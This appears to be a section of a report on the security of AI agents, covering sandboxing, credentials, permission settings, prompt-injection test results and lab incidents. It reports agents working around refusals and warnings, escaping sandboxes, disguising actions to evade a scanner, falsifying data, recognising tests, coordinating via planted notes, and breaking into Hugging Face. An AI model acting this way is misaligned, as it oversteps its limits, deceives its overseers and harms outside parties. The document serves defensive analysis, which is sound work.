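Anthropic argues that a sandbox for Claude Code needs both file isolation and network isolation, because an agent could use a gap in one to defeat the other. If a hijacked agent can read the whole disk and reach any website, it can send the developer's login keys to an attacker. Blocking network access prevents this, but an agent that can write anywhere on the disk may be able to remove the block, for example by altering a script that another program later runs outside the sandbox.

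Limits on file and network access matter even when nobody has tampered with the agent. Anthropic reports that in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but included a step to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeated runs. The model's defences had nothing unusual to detect because the request came from the user. Blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

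The protection also has to cover everything the agent uses. Claude Code's standard sandbox applies to the commands Claude runs and any programs they start, but not to the agent's built-in tools, the customer's own scripts or the outside tools the agent connects to. Anthropic tells customers to run all of Claude Code inside an isolated environment so that one boundary covers everything.

The usual network limit is an allowlist, a list of addresses the agent may contact. After the file leak from Claude Cowork described earlier, Anthropic began treating each entry on the list as permission to use every function available at that address. It fixed the leak by adding a proxy that inspects requests to its own service and passes only those carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. But the same problem can arise with other addresses. In Managed Agents, the setting that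 lets an agent download software packages also gives it access to GitHub and two similar sites, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. Those sites also accept uploads, so the setting may allow more than its name suggests.

Codex has a comparable weak point. An attacker can try to make a harmless-looking web address point to a machine inside the company's network, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI checks for this but warns that the check only reduces the risk, and it tells customers who expect such attacks to also block traffic at a lower level.

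### Different isolation for different users

Anthropic uses three isolation designs, partly because its customers differ in how well they can supervise an agent. In the ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's computer. Claude Code works on the developer's own machine and asks the developer, who can usually understand the command, to approve actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. Claude Cowork is for office workers, most of whom can't understand such commands, so its code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses which folders to share with it and can make them read-only, or allow changes but forbid deletion.

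Anthropic loosened the Cowork design because of practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside but still runs agent-written code inside, and judges that this reduced security only slightly. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some needed access to other programs on the computer. The customer now has to treat those tools like any other software an employee might install.

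Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Many companies run security software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but it couldn't detect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company may therefore have to choose between a well-contained agent and one that its existing security tools can monitor.

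Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that customers can run the agent's sandbox on their own infrastructure instead of Anthropic's, under their own security controls. Customers who do this take on some work that Anthropic would otherwise do, including building any proxy needed to keep credentials out of the sandbox.

### Whose authority an agent uses

An agent can act under a person's login, under a delegated credential that lets it do certain things on that person's behalf, or under its own account. The choice affects how much damage the agent can do and whether anyone can later tell who did it.

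Giving an agent a person's login is the easiest option to set up, but doing so with the shop finance manager's login creates the same problems as the support team's shared login. Delegation keeps the agent's access tied to the manager but can give the agent fewer powers than she has. It usually works through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. In an example from Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a user called Alice gives an agent a Slack credential for reading channels and writing messages.

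A vault stores credentials belonging to one end user. The deployer names the vault when it starts a session, so the record shows whose authority the agent had. Vaults also hide some secrets from the agent. If a service's key is normally read from a setting on the machine, the sandbox contains only a placeholder, and Anthropic substitutes the real key as the request leaves. The deployer can restrict the substitution to named websites and to the request's header, where most services look for a key. Without the header restriction, Anthropic also substitutes the key in the request's body, which the agent often assembles from material it is working on.

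Hiding the key protects it from theft, but the agent can still use it. If the key for the shop's payment system allows refunds of any size, an agent that never sees the key can still send $8,000 to the wrong person. The payment system has to limit refunds through the permissions it attaches to the key. Anthropic also says that some services exchange a stored secret for a temporary session token, which isn't hidden because it comes back into the sandbox in readable form.

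A stolen credential is less useful if it expires soon. Claude Cowork gets a token for each session, with fewer permissions than the user's, and the company can revoke it without locking the user out. Vaults accept OAuth tokens that expire, but Anthropic can renew them automatically for as long as the user's original grant lasts. Vaults also accept fixed tokens that need no renewal. If the shop withdraws a credential during a session, the change takes effect at Anthropic's next periodic check of the vault. A deployer who needs to cut off an agent within seconds should probably do it at the payment system.

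OpenAI has a similar store for its agents and ties each credential in it to one server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. Normally each employee approves each connection. Under an extension called enterprise-managed authorisation, the company uses its own sign-in system to control which employees may connect their agents to which servers, so it can also withdraw access centrally when someone leaves.

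Websites can't easily tell one company's agent from another's or from an impostor. Signed web requests are meant to solve this problem. The agent's operator attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, and the website checks it against the operator's published key. A valid signature is evidence of which operator sent the agent, but it doesn't show that the customer wanted the purchase the agent is making.

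An agent's actions are easiest to trace when it has its own account. Anthropic has administrators create a dedicated account for Claude Tag, another of its products, in certain company systems, such as the monitoring service Datadog. But a dedicated account may have access that the employee instructing the agent lacks. If a junior clerk can ask an agent with the finance team's permissions to issue a refund, the clerk has in effect gained those permissions. Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents should in general have their own identity or inherit the user's, and suspects the answer will be a mix of the two.

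### Fixed permissions and permissions that change with the task

A fixed permission, such as the $100 cap on refunds, applies whatever the customer says. But a rule broad enough for the whole job usually gives the agent more access than any single case requires. An agent that handles all refunds needs access to every order over a week, but to only one order while it handles the returned jacket.

Anthropic offers one alternative in Managed Agents, a setting called "auto". Anthropic's *Permission policies* says that the server evaluates each tool call separately, based on the tool, the details of the request, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for. It then runs the call, denies it or, if it can't decide, waits for approval. For example, the server could treat deleting a temporary file differently from deleting a folder of reports, even though both use the same tool. The deployer's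 software can't override a denial, but the deployer can choose a different setting for later sessions.

The weakness of this approach is how the server infers what the user wants. The server ignores statements of intent in web pages and tool results, which should make some prompt injection harder, but it accepts any that arrive as user messages. Many customer service agents pass on the customer's own words as user messages, so a customer who writes "please refund this to my other card" may help to get the refund allowed. Anthropic warns deployers about this and advises them to require approval for any tool they wouldn't let such a person use unsupervised.

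Google's security engineers have argued for a stricter combination, in which an agent has only the permissions its current task needs and ordinary software enforces those limits. At the refund desk, opening a case might create a permission to refund that order once, up to the price paid, and closing the case would cancel it. A manipulative customer could still get a refund for the jacket, but not for somebody else's order. Deciding what a task needs is simple for a refund but much harder for an instruction such as "sort out our accounts before the audit".

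Experts regard permissions for agents as unfinished work. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists ranked detailed permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the priorities they considered. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services or tools for overseeing agents. The participants set the ranking, but researchers from one of those companies helped design the interviews.

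### Limits on sub-agents

An agent can also give part of its work to other agents, known as sub-agents. If the shop wants to check 500 old refunds for mistakes, for example, one agent could divide them among several sub-agents and combine their findings. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* sets out the limits in Managed Agents as of November 2026. A sub-agent can't start sub-agents of its own. A session can have at most 25 sub-agent threads at a time, and a customer can list up to 20 different agents for the main agent to call on.

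These limits restrict the number of sub-agents more than their authority. All agents in a session share a sandbox, files and stored credentials, though each has its own conversation history. A deployer can still separate some powers by choosing which outside tools each listed agent may use. For example, it can give a research agent, but not the main agent, access to GitHub.

That separation works only for agents the deployer has listed. By default, the main agent can also define new sub-agents while it works, and these get the main agent's tools. The deployer can't restrict their tools individually and can only prevent this by turning the feature off. The feature is also on by default for customers who upgrade from an older version of the service that lacked it, so upgrading can expand what an existing agent is allowed to do.

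The main agent can also write a "dynamic workflow", a program that runs many agents in the background. Their threads don't count towards the limit of 25. The usual permission settings apply to each tool these agents call, but the workflow can start without anyone's approval. Anthropic suggests telling the main agent to describe its plan and wait for approval, but says that "nothing enforces this". The service does enforce a spending budget, and pauses the workflow when the session reaches it.

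Sub-agents can help protect the main agent from manipulation if they read untrusted documents and pass back only structured facts. At the refund desk, a sub-agent could read the customer's message and return an order number and a reason from a fixed list. But Anthropic warns that an attacker benefits if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than it would have trusted the original text. The protection depends on limiting what the sub-agent can pass on, because a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instructions to the main agent.

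### Which limits the customer can loosen

The spending budget holds whatever the model does, like a refund cap built into the payment system. The request to wait for a go-ahead is only an instruction, which the model might not follow. Anthropic makes the general point in its advice on network settings: "Model behavior is not a security control." It adds that an agent blocked by a website may try another way.

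OpenAI's automatic reviewer and Anthropic's "auto" setting both work outside the agent they check, so the agent can't simply ignore a denial. But they still rely on judgements about context, which can be wrong. Codex always asks for approval before it uses an outside tool marked as destructive, but this helps only if the tool's maker has marked it correctly.

The customer can weaken many of the enforced limits too. The table uses OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 and Anthropic's from November.

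| Setting | Default | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's machine: network | Off | Turn it on, with or without a list of approved sites |
| Codex on a developer's machine: files | Writes limited to the project and temporary folders | Add folders, or remove the sandbox |
| Codex: approvals | The user decides | Use the automatic reviewer, or never ask |
| Managed Agents: built-in tools, including commands | Run without asking | Require approval, or use "auto" |
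| Managed Agents: tools from MCP servers | Ask each time | Let trusted tools run without asking |
| Managed Agents: sub-agents that the agent defines itself | Allowed | Turn them off |
| Managed Agents: depth of delegation | One level | Nothing |

By default, Codex gives developers a fairly restricted agent, while Managed Agents lets the agent run commands without approval. The Managed Agents sandbox is separate from the customer's own computers, which reduces the risk, but the risk still depends heavily on what the agent can reach from the sandbox. In May 2026 Anthropic described the default as full internet access apart from a general safety blocklist. Its November documentation recommends limiting the agent to a list of sites unless it must reach sites that the customer can't name in advance.

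Other products have different defaults. On a developer's machine, Claude Code starts read-only and asks before running most commands, and the developer turns on the sandbox separately. Claude Code's cloud sessions can reach software registries and other approved sites by default, according to Anthropic. In Codex's cloud version, the agent works offline by default. Before the agent starts, the system can use the network to install software, and it removes any stored secrets.

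Customers can turn off both the Codex sandbox and all approvals with a single option, whose name begins with "dangerously". OpenAI limits its own employees to the read-only and project-folder modes through central settings they can't override. Claude Code also lets an organisation distribute permission settings to all its developers, but individual developers can customise them, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. A deployer should therefore check which settings its staff can override.

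### What the engineering documents can establish

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, so he praised Anthropic's account of its designs (Willison, 2026). Both labs also give customers some way to check the sandboxes themselves. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under the Codex sandbox, so a customer can see what it blocks, and Anthropic has published the code of the sandbox used in Claude Code.

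This is enough to answer the yardstick's first question for several controls. "Codex cannot use the network unless the user turns it on" is a specific claim that a deployer could test in an afternoon. But a test of the intended behaviour can miss other failures. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code from such a folder run before the user had answered. A test that checked only whether the question appeared would have missed them. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user agrees before it reads the folder's settings.

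Anthropic concludes from its own failures that well-established isolation software held up while the parts it had built around that software broke. An outside test of Managed Agents only partly fits this conclusion. The security company Pluto Security reported that the product's network controls held up, but that the sandbox could reach some Anthropic systems that were not on the customer's list. The service can't work without this connection, but a company that has to document everything its agent can contact would need to know about it.

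The documents give few figures for how often the controls fail, and some of the figures measure something else. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent in internal use, but this measures how many interruptions users avoided, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. A more relevant figure is available for Claude Code's automatic approval mode, which Anthropic says catches about 83 per cent of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. The documents give no equivalent figure for the sandboxes. We can't work out a failure rate from three reported flaws without knowing how many people were looking for them and how hard they looked.

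## What controlled tests of agents have measured

In controlled tests, researchers can attack an agent thousands of times, or tempt it to break a rule, and record what it does. The newest models do much better on these tests than the 2024 model that CAISI's testers hijacked 81 per cent of the time. But results vary greatly with the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

### How often prompt injection works

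OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. In a direct attack, GPT-Red writes as the user and tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, it plants text in material the model reads. A refund agent faces both, since a customer can type a false claim of authority or hide one in a scanned receipt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 99.79 per cent of indirect ones, which means 0.21 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded. The success rate of indirect attacks against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.77 per cent, about 18 times as high, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

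In OpenAI's test against an older model, GPT-5.1, the automated attacker GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13 per cent. Contests among human attackers may therefore have understated how vulnerable agents were. But OpenAI also trains its models to resist this kind of automated attacker, so part of Astra's improvement may be specific to such attackers.

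Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a partial check on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol using 1,810 attacks from contests it had run earlier in 2026. The attacks had goals such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker would succeed at least once 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The set of attacks was fixed, so an attacker who could adapt would probably do better.

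Anthropic's tests allow attackers to adapt. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in May 2026, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.5 per cent succeeded with them. VentureBeat also covered the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which shows that an attacker's chance of getting through rises with repeated attempts. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the attacker had got through by the 200th attempt in 78.6 per cent of cases. With safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent.

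| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks from GPT-Red | One (average) | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's fixed set | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's fixed set | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in a browser | Adaptive attacker | One | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Repeated attempts | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |

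Readers can't use the table to rank the two companies, because the companies used different attacks on different kinds of agent. The table also doesn't show that Claude got worse between February and May. In the browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7 per cent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

The safeguards helped far more in some rows than in others. They stopped about 59 in 60 of the single attempts that would otherwise have hijacked Opus 4.8, but after 200 attempts on Opus 4.6, they had lowered the success rate by only about a quarter. A deployer who reads only the single-attempt figure could easily overestimate the safeguards.

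A newer model isn't always safer, and models with similar names aren't always equally safe. On an older OpenAI test of known attacks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, which are failure rates of 0.2 and 3.7 per cent. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small trade site, reports that GPT-6 Sol let through 2.87 per cent of indirect attacks. If OpenAI used the same test for Astra and GPT-6 Sol, a company that switched from Astra to GPT-6 Sol would let through nearly 14 times as many of these attacks.

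### From one attempt to two hundred

Suppose an attack works 1 per cent of the time and an agent faces 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent. In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate of one attempt. At Astra's rate of 0.21 per cent, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

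Real attempts often aren't independent. At a success rate of 17.8 per cent per attempt, 25 independent attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 would have succeeded at least once 99 per cent of the time, yet the attacker still failed in more than a fifth of cases after 200 attempts. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario in five and never in the others, the success rate would be 20 per cent after one attempt and still 20 per cent after 200. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 given earlier show a smaller effect of the same kind. A success rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt would grow to about 9.5 per cent over 100 independent attempts, but Anthropic measured 5 to 6 per cent.

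Dependence between attempts can also hurt a deployer. A fraudster whose story works on the refund agent can reuse it and post it online for others. Every shop that runs the same model may then lose money in the same week. So the formula is a reasonable guide to unrelated mistakes on ordinary orders, but not to losses from determined attackers.

The same caution applies to perfect scores. With safeguards on and step-by-step reasoning off, no attack on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 129 browser environments. Even if each environment counts as an independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (three divided by 129).

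### Overstepping during office work

OpenAI also tested how its agents behave when the task itself is difficult. The agents worked in email, messaging, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be finished safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval.

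| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

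The confirmation policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than Astra, which made fewer mistakes without it. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks hard, so a shop shouldn't expect 4 per cent of its refunds to go wrong. Astra's remaining failures are still relevant to a shop, because they were mostly unauthorised payments and data leaks, and a refund agent can cause both.

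Other tests began just after something had blocked the agent. When Codex's automatic reviewer had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal 5 per cent of the time, usually with a very similar action, and Astra never did. When the software had given a warning such as "access denied", GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way through in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI says that its other controls would plausibly have stopped many of the workarounds. But 19 per cent is still a high rate for an agent whose permissions may contain mistakes.

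OpenAI also planted a forbidden shortcut in some extremely difficult hacking exercises, where cheating was far easier than solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. GPT-6 Cyber, a closely related model for security specialists, stayed within bounds 99.93 per cent of the time on this test, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, so it did occasionally break the rules.

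The test closest to ordinary work used 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had previously given to Codex. OpenAI kept each conversation up to its last step, had the new model take that step, and used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. Its monitoring software flagged behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks with Astra could expect about six such flags.

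Some of the flagged cases would worry companies that deploy agents. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper access to every available action in three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. Astra also searched for credentials more often than its predecessor, though it received fewer flags overall. Limiting what each login can do would reduce the damage in cases like these without changing the model.

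OpenAI designed all these tests, and in the coding simulation it used its own software to identify misbehaviour, so the count of 34 excludes any misbehaviour the software missed. But the company built the tests with refusals and warnings after it had finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model to pass them. It also warns that a score of zero on the planted shortcut doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

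### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came across unsanctioned action by agents in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had real internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

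AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

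Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2 per cent, with a usual 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14 per cent. This interval is less informative than it looks because the overall rate depends on how often AISI happened to use each model. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, out of 43 in which it was used (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one out of 35 (about 3 per cent), and the other five models had none in 44.

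The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one bad run, used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained line of activity. The standard interval of 4.5 to 14 per cent assumes 122 independent trials, so the true uncertainty is wider.

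AISI's set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within the agent's scope. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and some that they couldn't, but nobody told the agents what they could do on the open internet. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to finish properly. A deployer can easily make similar mistakes. For example, a refund agent told to "resolve every complaint", but given no tool for issuing store credit, can't complete its task within its limits.

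### Repeating the behaviour in a simulation

AISI then built a test for this behaviour that could not harm outsiders. The agent faces a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other AI models imitate the websites and people the agent deals with. AISI again turned off the cyber classifiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

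This ranking reverses the one in OpenAI's tests, where Astra overstepped far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be right. Astra could overstep less often in most situations and still be more likely to finish an elaborate attack in this one, partly because it is better at hacking. Deployers therefore can't assume that a model that oversteps less often on average is safer for every task.

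OpenAI published a different set of AISI's results in the system card. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent. The 12 and 29.2 per cent figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of scoring it, so averaging them or treating the gap as a trend would be a mistake.

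The comparison between 60 and 2 is more useful, because AISI changed only the instructions. Clearer wording made the behaviour 30 times rarer with almost no effort, so deployers should state what is out of bounds. But they can't rely on wording alone, because with 2 failures in 500 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.4 per cent. A firewall that blocked the outside addresses would have stopped those two attempts as well.

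Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that no person had written the reply. Some companies' mailboxes and ticketing systems also send automatic replies. An agent that asks before acting is safer only if silence or a standard reply can't count as approval.

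### The case that disabled safeguards overstate the risk

OpenAI objects that tests with lowered safeguards don't show how its models ordinarily behave in public products. AISI agrees that its July set-up doesn't reflect how labs offer models to the public, and says it has no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Customers normally get the filters as well as the model, which is a good reason not to apply the 8.2 or 29.2 per cent figures to a shop's refund agent. Anthropic's browser results show that safeguards can make a large difference.

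But the finding still matters to deployers because it shows what a model may do when a filter misses something. The 57.1 per cent success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards on shows that filters can miss a lot. A filter for hacking would also probably ignore three refunds of $90 made to get around a $100 cap, because they don't look like a cyberattack. And some customers do get a less restricted product. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals to a small group of approved users of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

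Other tests turn the safeguards off to measure how much damage an agent could do if it overstepped. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a company network that the institute built without planting any weakness for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

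AISI had authorised those break-ins, so the results don't show how often an agent would attempt one uninvited. The network also had no security staff to respond, and an error in its router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. For companies that deploy agents, the main consequence is that a rare overstep could do more damage than it would have a year earlier. A sandbox that has never been tested against a capable attacker may not contain an agent that can break into a well-defended network.

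### Models that recognise a test

Switching off safeguards tends to make test results look worse than those in real use, but results can look better if the model recognises the test. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model had mentioned this, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that recognition doesn't explain the whole improvement. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI's check would miss those cases.

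Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra for deception over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra didn't falsify data in any of 20,000 runs. Based on sample size alone, the true rate for this task would be below about 0.015 per cent. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it had to think. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence either way.

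More runs can't solve this problem. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, repeating the test only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra frequently considered whether AISI's attack scenario was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified details that showed it was. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the 29.2 per cent figure would be much weaker evidence of how it would act against real systems. AISI was running further experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

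However, a model can be wrong about whether it is in a test. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models described real parts of their surroundings as simulated and then exceeded their scope. In the July runs the targets were real people, and AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised this. The idea that an agent misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is at stake therefore shouldn't reassure deployers.

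OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, while scoring about the same on most alignment tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean the situation is getting worse, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. That seems a fair reason to give the scores less weight, but it doesn't show that the newer model behaves worse in real use.

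### The release OpenAI held back

Internal tests seem to have kept at least one model off the market. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news article, links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

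OpenAI gave something up by delaying GPT-6.1, so the delay is better evidence of a working process than a promise in a safety framework. The reason for the delay also matters to companies that deploy agents, because an agent that exceeds its scope can do harm even if nobody has attacked it. But one shelved model can't show how many problems the tests miss. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how often GPT-6.1 overstepped, in what tasks, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted.

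OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, about seven weeks after the reports of the shelving. By then it had begun to require safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. OpenAI also said that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, so a shop that used one of them for refunds would still need to check the payment record itself.

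## What the labs' own agent incidents show

Incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a long series of incidents in the second half of 2026. Most happened while the labs were training or testing models, and in several cases the lab took months to notice.

### A model that wouldn't give up

Earlier in the year OpenAI had let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong. In one case OpenAI tested the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted its result publicly. Earlier models had stopped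 at the same barrier. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method and later used it.

In another task the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and wrote in its reasoning that this was to avoid the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately isn't enough for an agent that works for days, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve.

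OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. OpenAI said the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, but gave no figures. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including an attempt to log in to other employees' machines and a command that would have shut down every process the agent was allowed to stop if it had not timed out. A company running a payment system might consider that command more serious.

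OpenAI restored limited access and, on 20 July, reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That same day, its security staff found evidence linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The report covered staff use of the model, but the break-in came from OpenAI's research systems, where the company monitored agents less closely.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. It turned the hacking filters off, as AISI did in its own tests. The sandboxes could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and many shared a credential for it. The table shows how agents used that server, starting in May with other agents that were in training.

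| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another on the package server | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Responders traced an alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
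| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the compromise, removed the shared credential and blocked the known routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed | Tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Tests continued |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of some of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and link its agents to Hugging Face |

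OpenAI's staff therefore had a first sign more than six weeks before the break-in and an alert from the test itself two weeks before. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating, so they repaired a server without recognising the behaviour that had damaged it. The repair kept the agents off the internet for about a day.

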